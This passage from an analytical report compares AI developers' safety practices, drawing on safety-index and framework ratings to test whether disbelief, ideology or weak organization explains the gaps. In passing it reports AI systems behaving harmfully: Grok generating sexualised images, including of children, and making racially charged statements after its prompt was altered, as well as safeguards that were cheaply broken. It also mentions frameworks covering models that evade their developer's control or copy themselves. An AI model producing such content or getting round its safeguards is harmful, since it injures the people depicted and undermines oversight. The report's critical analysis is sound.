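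Disbelief could contribute indirectly, because managers who don't expect a catastrophe may see little point in risk committees and audits. But Cohere is also one of the smaller companies in the study, and a shortage of staff would lead to much the same document.

### Meta, where the leaders changed

Meta comes closest to an experiment, because its leaders' stated views changed while the company stayed rich. Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used to argue harder against the idea of existential risk from AI than anyone else at the major developers. Meta's president of global affairs compared the debate to a moral panic. But Zuckerberg was never a complete sceptic. In 2024 he said that the focus on bioweapons made sense and that he worried about an untrustworthy government or company getting the strongest AI.

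In mid-2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang to lead its new Superintelligence Labs, and LeCun left that November. Shortly before joining Meta, Wang wrote with Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, that superintelligent systems could enable "rogue actors to engineer bioweapons".

The second version of Meta's framework added loss of control over AI, with two scenarios in which critical safeguards fail. It also mentions wider worries, such as models copying themselves and people losing skills by relying on AI, but makes no binding commitments about them.

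Meta removed its two firmest rules in the same revision that expanded the range of dangers its framework covers. The response to a model at the "critical" risk level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response at the "high" level changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place is poor evidence that the new leaders made a difference, because its score rose by only 0.22 points. Meta had already gained 0.41 points between the first two editions, before Wang could have had much influence, although the institute also revised its indicators between those editions.

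Part of the latest rise could also come directly from the leaders' statements, because the index has an indicator for acknowledging extreme risks. If the indicators in that domain are weighted equally, moving from an F to an A on this one would add about 0.07 points, less than a third of the rise. The reviewers also credited Meta with more internal and external testing, which statements alone can't produce.

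Several other things changed between the December and July editions, or not long before:

- Meta kept the weights of its new main model, Muse Spark, to itself, after years of releasing the Llama models.
- California's SB 53 took effect in January, and European enforcement was approaching. The Californian law covers models that evade their developer's control, so Meta's lawyers could have asked for the new section on that risk.
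- The institute added two indicators, and the review panel changed.

We can't separate these causes by looking at one company. Meta's tone, framework and testing all moved in the same direction after the reshuffle, which supports the belief explanation. But Meta still has an F for existential safety, and industry groups it belongs to kept opposing safety laws, most recently in Illinois, which weakens that explanation. On balance, Meta is weak evidence that leaders' beliefs affect what a company tests and writes down, but no evidence that those beliefs make a company give anything up.

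Disbelief is also a poor explanation for Meta's record on ordinary product safety. Court filings unsealed in January 2026 alleged that Zuckerberg had approved giving minors access to romantic and sexual chatbots despite warnings from his staff. Meta called this a selective reading of the documents. If the allegation is true, the decision had little to do with anyone's view of superintelligence.

### xAI, whose founder has always warned

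Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. He told senators in 2023 that there was some chance AI would kill everyone, and repeated the warning to jurors in 2026 during his lawsuit against Altman. Two other xAI founders signed the 2023 public statement on extinction risk. In 2024 Musk supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have bound his own company. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed it.

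Although xAI's founder believes AI could pose an existential risk, the Future of Life Institute found no existential safety strategy at the company and no sign that it had built on its early efforts. His belief has not been enough to put xAI among the leaders in safety.

A defender of the disbelief explanation could reply that xAI's day-to-day managers don't share Musk's beliefs. The reviewers did notice a gap between what Musk says and what xAI says and does. But this reply makes the explanation much weaker, because it moves the cause from what the leader believes to whether the organization acts on it.

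Belief in danger can also lead a company to hurry. A founder who expects others to build dangerous AI anyway may decide that the best protection is to build it first. Musk has said that in the long run AI will be in charge, "not humans", and someone who believes that may see less point in elaborate plans to control it. This would explain the missing strategy better than disbelief does, but it is a guess about his reasoning.

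### The case for open weights

Open release is the clearest example of a principle that conflicts with some safety measures. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models are inherently safer because many outsiders can examine them and no single company holds all the power. Mistral made a similar argument when Axios asked about its last place in the index. It said the institute's approach penalises open-source work like its own, that its customers can build in the controls they need, and that it is risky to let a few firms decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everybody.

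This argument has some merit, because a hospital or ministry that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to trust a supplier on another continent. But a customer who can add controls can also remove them. The institute lists open releases from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, and none has safeguards designed to survive retraining by a hostile user.

Whether the index is unfair to Mistral depends on how many of its 37 indicators an open-weight developer cannot satisfy.

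| What the index looks for | Effect of releasing the weights |
|---|---|
| Safeguards that survive retraining | Nobody can yet guarantee this |
| Watermarks in text | Users can switch them off on their own copies |
| Risk treatment, including monitoring and protection of weights | Partly impossible after release |
| User privacy | Easier, and the index counts private hosting as evidence |
| Dangerous-capability tests, uplift trials and outside testing | None |
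| Framework, whistleblowing policy and behaviour specification | None |
| Answering the survey | None |

The first three rows of the table correspond to three indicators. If Mistral got an F on all three and reviewers weighted indicators equally within each domain, changing those grades to A would raise its score from 0.33 to about 0.64, which is level with xAI's score and still an F. The objection is fair for those indicators, but it can't explain most of the gap between Mistral and the leaders.

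Other developers have also combined open releases with safety work. Meta published its first framework while it was still releasing its main models openly, and NVIDIA publishes both open models and a framework. Z.ai also releases its main models openly and has the best AIR-Bench result in the table. Testing before release arguably matters more for an open developer, because it cannot take the model back afterwards.

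Mistral could have earned credit for its argument that open models guard against an extreme concentration of power. The institute's indicator on existential safety strategy covers how a company would prevent such a concentration, but the institute found no public strategy from Mistral on this or anything else in that domain.

Meta's change of course suggests that openness was partly a business choice. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released, and its Muse Spark model is closed. He gave safety as his reason, and he may have been sincere. But if a belief in openness had caused Meta's earlier gaps, they should have mostly disappeared when that belief weakened, and Meta still trails all three leaders in every domain.

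### Grok and the dislike of restrictions

xAI's creed, if it has one, concerns what a model may say and make. Musk has promoted Grok as a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals, and the company offers its models to the military "without ideological constraints". Ideology would then predict weak limits on content and decent work elsewhere.

The content limits failed badly. Over one 24-hour period in January 2026, Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour on X, Musk's social network. Researchers estimated that it made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. In March three teenagers brought a class action alleging that people had used Grok to turn their photos into child sexual abuse material.

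xAI's first public response, on 4 January, fits the creed well. It warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, so responsibility lay with the user and the tool could stay as it was. Eleven days later the company announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people into revealing clothes. Reporters then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

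Ideology can explain xAI's permissive rules about adult content and perhaps its slow first response. It can't explain the images of children, because xAI itself prohibited illegal content. It also doesn't explain why the fix didn't cover the app, since by then the company had decided that the restriction was right.

The test results also contradict the idea that xAI refuses to restrict its models in general. By the institute's figures, Grok 4.3 answered 44% of a set of hazardous virology questions that experts thought a model should refuse, compared with 42% for Claude Opus 4.7, 84% for GPT-5.5 and nearly all for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok came third of eight overall on the Center for AI Safety's tests. xAI evidently trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, although the refusals may not hold up against an attacker, given how cheaply FAR.AI broke a later Grok's safeguards.

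xAI's failing grade for current harms seems to come more from the image scandal than from its test scores. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if disbelief explained the gaps, because Grok's safeguards were relatively strong for plain questions about viruses but weak for a harm that everybody recognises.

Opposition to censorship doesn't explain many of xAI's other gaps, such as its vague wording on security against theft, because they have nothing to do with content.

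### Conviction or deference in China

The Chinese developers have said too little for outsiders to identify an ideology. Beijing reportedly instructed DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, so Liang's silence doesn't reveal what he thinks. One DeepSeek researcher, Chen Deli, told a state-backed conference that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, which doesn't suggest that the company dismisses the risks.

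Z.ai is the most puzzling of the three. Its chief executive signed the superintelligence statement, and the company told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal strategy for existential risk but hasn't published it because solutions are still uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same uncertainty but still publish a good deal.

Deference to the government doesn't imply disbelief either. China's non-binding safety framework calls for strict prevention of any loss of control that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity", so a company that simply repeated official views would profess concern about catastrophe. DeepSeek and Alibaba also engage with safety rules, mainly on subjects that regulators have already taken up. They have helped draft national standards on basic security and on labelling AI content.

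These developers don't seem to share a belief in openness, since Alibaba keeps its strongest model closed. DeepSeek and Z.ai release their main models openly, perhaps on principle or because it helps a challenger win users abroad.

Deference to binding rules seems the best explanation for all three companies, though mostly because there is so little evidence for any other. If China made tests for catastrophic risk compulsory and the companies quickly produced good ones, that would support this explanation, because a company with a real objection would be slower or would argue.

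### How to tell belief from convenient talk

Each side accuses the other of talking in its own interest. Mensch says that his rivals spread fear to keep out competitors. *Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026) points out that his own case for open models is also a sales pitch, since he warns businesses that closed providers keep their data and compete with them, and then offers them Mistral. A view can be both profitable and sincere, so a profit motive doesn't show whether either side believes what it says.

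Statements that go against the speaker's own interests are more useful. Musk's support for SB 1047 is better evidence of belief than his warnings, because the bill would have applied to xAI. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which binds it, and gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards, although Mensch could reply that regulation hurts smaller rivals more. Altman asked senators for federal licensing in 2023, then told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". Either his beliefs changed or he had more to lose by acting on them in 2025.

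Actions that cost a developer money are even better evidence of what it believes. Constantin mentions that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026, saying that the model did not meet its safety standards. The company gave up a product it had already paid to develop, at least for a while. Outsiders can't rule out that the model also had commercial flaws, but the cancellation is stronger evidence than a speech.

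Another check is whether a company guards against the dangers its own leader names. Mensch told *Le Monde* in February 2026 that the biggest near-term risk was AI's massive influence on how people think and vote, yet by June Mistral had reported no tests for manipulation. Mensch also says companies need ways to contain AI agents and that Mistral supplies its customers with monitoring systems. But Mistral's model scored 90.9 on a test of how well agents resist attacks, where lower is better, while OpenAI's scored 41.5. Disbelief in extinction risk can't explain weak work on risks Mensch accepts, so something else must also be holding Mistral back.

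A company that sincerely doubts the risk also has an easy way to make its case. If Mistral's models can't help a novice make a pathogen, the company could run the tests and publish the results, which would do more to discredit its rivals than another interview. It could also say in advance what result would change its mind. If a company refuses to run the tests, it is harder to believe that it is confident about the facts.

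European law may soon provide a cleaner test. The EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), after the institute had finished grading. If Mistral now produces a serious framework while Mensch still dismisses the risks, his disbelief was never much of an obstacle. If it files a thin one that leaves out catastrophic risks, the disbelief explanation will look much more plausible.

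## Testing whether weak organization explains the gaps

A company can have enough money for safety work, accept that the risks are real, and still not do the work because it is nobody's job. Outsiders can't observe this directly, so they have to look for signs such as missed deadlines, broken promises, unanswered surveys, the lack of a safety team, and the failure to name anyone who can stop a release.

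Governance grades can't show whether weak organization explains the gaps, because raters deduct marks directly for several signs of weak organization. It is more useful to compare different parts of one company's record and to look for failures the company itself wanted to avoid.

### Safety staff at xAI

The reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The Future of Life Institute asks companies in its survey how many technical staff work mainly on safety research, but xAI did not reply. Among the other companies, only Z.ai gave a number. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic four research areas and Meta two teams. Google DeepMind's column has no answer to the question.

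Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court in June 2026. Kim alleges that xAI fired him for raising concerns about safety (Сизов, 2026, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*). He says he complained repeatedly that the company was not prioritizing safety as it developed Grok. He worried that the chatbot could stir up discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction.

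These are one side's allegations, and Kim now runs an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). In October a former xAI engineer made similar claims to the New York City Council, according to Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026). That engineer was probably Kim, so the testimony adds little independent support.

According to the complaint, Kim worked on reassessing Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies after it compared itself to Hitler in July 2025. This counts slightly in xAI's favour, because the company put at least one person on the problem, though only after the public had seen it.

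Departures are a weaker sign than they might seem, because the two companies that lead the index also lost safety researchers. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, some with public warnings. The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that around 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video generator at xAI's successor lost their jobs within a week. They weren't safety staff as such, but some of them presumably knew how the tool's safeguards worked.

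### Failures that xAI had reason to avoid

Some of xAI's mistakes had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. In February 2025 somebody changed Grok's system prompt without authorization, and the chatbot began to censor political content. In May it happened again, and Grok made racially charged statements. Both incidents embarrassed xAI and damaged its main product. If the company's account is right, staff could still change the prompt without approval three months after the first incident. Disbelief in catastrophic risk doesn't explain that, and requiring a second person to approve each change would have taken very little effort.

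xAI's legal status is another example. It became a benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024. But from November 2024 it described itself in court as a benefit corporation, and it did so again as late as May 2025. This could have been a simple failure to tell the lawyers. It could also have been convenient, since xAI was suing OpenAI at the time.

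The missed deadlines fit the same pattern. xAI had only a draft safety framework when the Seoul deadline arrived in February 2025, and took another six months to finish it. It also published Grok 4's model card late.

The unanswered survey is harder to interpret and is weak evidence about how xAI manages safety. The Future of Life Institute says that this was xAI's first failure to respond since the first edition. The survey went out in April, after SpaceX had confirmed its purchase of xAI in February 2026 and before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public in June. Companies usually restrict what they tell outsiders before a share sale, so lawyers may have stopped the reply. It is also possible that the person who used to fill in the survey had left.

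xAI's own framework is better evidence. Stelling and colleagues gave it 50% each for its leaders' stated commitment to safety and for its risk culture. But it got 10% for explaining how the company decides whether to release a model, while nine of the twelve companies got at least 50%. It got 0% for reporting risks to senior managers or the board. xAI wrote fairly well about its attitudes and badly about who does what. This is what one might expect if a few people wrote the document without the power to commit anybody else.

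### Who can stop a release

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets compare who makes release decisions under the five published frameworks.

| Developer | Who decides | Who could overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of decisions, but it is unclear whether they have a veto |
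| OpenAI | Its leadership, on advice from a Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Not specified |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The board oversees compliance but has no stated power over releases |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified |

xAI does say that it will give each risk an owner, who must work to reduce it. But it also says that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a test reveals, without saying who weighs them. A risk owner who reports a bad result therefore can't tell from the framework whether anybody has to act on it.

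Even the better arrangements give the chief executive a lot of discretion. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or, as Stelling and colleagues point out, decide without consulting it. Any board can in principle overrule its managers, but OpenAI is the only one of the five whose framework gives a board committee this power over releases.

Google DeepMind doesn't tell the public who makes the final decision either, yet it ranks third, so this gap isn't a reliable sign that a company is lagging. A company can evidently do good research and testing without disclosing who decides.

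### Google DeepMind's unclear authority

SaferAI gave Google DeepMind only 11% for governance, less than Naver or xAI. The index's reviewers criticised the company's lack of clear authority over safety decisions, and the institute says it is unclear which body could halt a release independently of the executives. The company's research is strong, so its record looks like the uneven work that weak organization would produce.

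But an older version of its framework named three bodies that could review its response to a dangerous model: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Stelling and colleagues found that the next version replaced all three with "appropriate governance function". The older wording was also vague, because it joined the bodies with "and/or". Still, Google knew which groups did this work and removed their names, which suggests it was wary of making commitments more than confused about who does what.

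Whistleblowing allows a rough check because both raters assessed it, using different evidence. The Future of Life Institute scored 29 features of each company's policy and used private details from the survey. SaferAI considered only the text of each company's framework.

| Developer | Institute's score for the policy (out of 10) | SaferAI's score for the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 90% |
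| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 25% |
| Meta | 4.7 | 10% or less |
| xAI | 1.0 | 75% |

Google DeepMind has a policy about as good as Anthropic's but leaves it out of its framework. xAI promises protection in its framework but has shown little of the system behind it. That system may be somewhat better than xAI's score of 1.0 suggests, because the score is based on answers to an earlier survey and the institute gave zero for anything it had no information about. Even so, the governance scores probably understate how well organized Google DeepMind is (11%) and may well overstate how well organized xAI is (16%).

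### Meta's enforcement of its non-disparagement agreement

Meta's whistleblowing policy got a fair score, but reviewers marked the company down for how it treats critics. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote the memoir *Careless People*, Meta argued that she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling now bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

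The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy 0 out of 10 on whether it states that such agreements can't prevent people from reporting safety concerns. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got 9, and OpenAI got 7. As far as outsiders can tell, Meta's policy never ruled out what the company did. Winning an arbitration case also takes a competent legal department, so the case looks more like a deliberate choice than a result of poor organization.

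Meta's plans for reporting AI risks do have a design weakness. Under a new procedure, employees will be able to report breaches of the safety framework confidentially or anonymously. The reports will go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The last two also approve releases, so a complaint about a release could go to the person who approved it. Anthropic lets staff report to an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command, and sends complaints about the officer to a board member.

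### Companies score well where they already have the machinery

Large companies tend to do best on practices they needed before they had AI safety frameworks. Amazon has the top score for securing models against theft (74%), and its framework cites a key-management service from its own cloud business. Microsoft is second at 49%. It also has the best score for internal audit (50%), because it says its existing auditors cover the framework. NVIDIA has the top score for risk culture (75%), for making risk part of its engineers' and product managers' daily work.

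The pattern holds more broadly across SaferAI's four dimensions. The first column below averages the scores for identifying and analysing risks, and the second averages the scores for safeguards and governance.

| Developer | Describing and measuring risks | Safeguards and governance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30% | 36.5% |
| Meta | 25% | 17.5% |
| Anthropic | 23.5% | 45% |
| Google DeepMind | 21.5% | 19% |
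| xAI | 21.5% | 10.5% |
| Amazon | 13.5% | 22.5% |
| NVIDIA | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 26% |
| Median of all twelve | 15.5% | 18.8% |

Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA all score below the median for describing risks. Microsoft and Amazon score above the median for safeguards and governance, and NVIDIA scores close to it. xAI shows nearly the reverse pattern, describing risks better than most companies but receiving the third-lowest score for addressing them.

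This suggests that weak organization explains the gaps better than disbelief in the risks does. A company that dismissed catastrophic risks would probably describe them badly, but it might still have good security and auditors for ordinary business reasons. xAI and Meta show the opposite pattern. Amazon probably outscored Anthropic on security because its cloud customers have been asking about encryption for years and it could reuse the answers, not because it worries more about someone stealing a dangerous model.

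One good analyst can write a convincing description of a biological attack, but safeguards need whole departments to cooperate. xAI's better score for describing risks may therefore reflect a few capable people more than the company's beliefs, which weakens the comparison.

Having audit and security departments doesn't guarantee high scores either. Google and Meta surely have both, but they scored 10% and 0% for internal audit, and Meta scored 10% for securing models. Despite their experience, Microsoft and Amazon scored 24% and 22% for governance overall, behind Anthropic's 49% and OpenAI's 35%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need different governance from an ordinary business, or that big companies haven't made the effort to apply their experience to their frameworks. The second explanation would itself be a failure of organization, since the auditors and the AI researchers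 work for the same company.

### Whether weak organization is only a symptom

A company that cared enough about safety could build the organization it lacks. Anthropic is only about two years older than xAI, and it has created a Responsible Scaling Officer role, a way to report breaches anonymously, and a trust with a say over its board. xAI was also organized enough to go from incorporation to a frontier model in a little over two years. Its weakness is mainly in safety, which suggests that its managers put their effort elsewhere.

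If so, disbelief in the risks could still be the root cause. Leaders who think the risks are remote won't hire a safety team, and outsiders will later see missed deadlines and vague responsibilities. Changes to Meta's framework give this view some support. The first version referred only to a leadership team, but the one published in April 2026, after new leaders had arrived, names two officials who can approve a model. People who think a safety job matters will presumably want to know who holds it.

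xAI is a problem for this view, given its founder's long record of warnings. Low priority seems a better description than disbelief, because a chief executive can sincerely fear AI and still put the next release first every week. The unauthorized prompt changes also suggest that some of xAI's disorganization is real and not just a side effect of its leaders' opinions, since the company failed to control something it plainly cared about.

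The explanation is much harder to test on the other lagging developers. Reviewers raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly for having dedicated safety teams, but neither company has published a framework. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblowing policy but hasn't published it. Outsiders know almost nothing about how DeepSeek organizes safety work. These companies may be well organized for the duties they recognize but not consider a framework one of those duties.

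### What companies changed after criticism

A company's response to criticism can help show whether a gap comes from inattention or refusal. A company that quickly makes an easy fix after people complain probably had no strong objection and just hadn't got round to it. Inattention is an unlikely explanation if the company knows about an easily fixed gap and leaves it open for years.

| Change | What happened shortly before | Did an AI law require it at the time? |
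|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, in a public copy from October 2024 | Resignations and a dispute over non-disparagement clauses | No |
| xAI's draft framework, February 2025 | A score of 0 out of 5 from SaferAI, then the Seoul deadline | No |
| xAI's publication of Grok's system prompts, 2025 | Two unauthorized changes | No |
| OpenAI's revision of its whistleblowing policy, January 2026 | California's SB 53 took effect | Possibly in part |
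| Meta's new reporting procedure, still in preparation in mid-2026 | The same law | Probably in part |

OpenAI's original policy and xAI's published system prompts look most like fixes for inattention. Both companies acted after bad publicity, and neither needed much money or new research. Even a cheap fix needs someone responsible for it after the press coverage ends. OpenAI has kept its policy up to date. xAI promised to update its published prompts regularly, but when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, the latest update was from December 2025.

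It is hard to attribute much change to the ratings themselves. In October 2024, SaferAI's founder hoped that xAI would publish something within six months. xAI did so in four, but the Seoul deadline could explain the timing equally well. When xAI and Google DeepMind later revised their frameworks, they removed commitments that SaferAI had given them credit for.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, is more optimistic. He told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. More than half of them took part in 2026, up from little or no interest at first. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but to answer 35 questions about its safety work, a company must at least find someone who knows the answers.

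The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five of the nine places in the July index. If answering had nothing to do with rank, this would happen less than 1% of the time. But answering earns a company some credit directly, and Z.ai in fifth place leads Alibaba Cloud in sixth by only 0.01 points, so that credit could have put Z.ai ahead. Better-organized companies may also find it easier to reply.

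Gains in openness can disappear. Stanford's transparency scores fell between 2024 and 2025. If changes to the index don't fully explain the fall, companies may have improved their disclosure while the index was new and then lost interest.

### Separating the effect of ratings from that of new laws

SB 53 may explain recent changes at Meta and OpenAI. Meta's planned procedure will cover any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is almost word for word the law's language, so Meta's lawyers very likely started from the statute. OpenAI dated its revised whistleblowing policy 12 January 2026, eleven days after the law took effect, so the law plausibly prompted that revision too. Neither change is therefore much evidence of how the company responds to a bad grade.

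SB 53 also requires a company's framework to describe its internal governance, and the xAI framework the reviewers read was older than the law. If xAI names a decision-maker in a later version, the change will probably be due more to the law than to the ratings.

Google DeepMind's whistleblowing policy is a clearer case. The institute has graded companies on whether they publish such policies since at least July 2025. SB 53 requires a reporting channel but doesn't require the company to publish its policy. The EU Code of Practice, which Google signed, mentions publication on the company's website only as one way to keep workers informed. Google DeepMind has already shown its policy to the people who grade the company, and publishing it would earn some credit, so the company has probably decided not to publish it.
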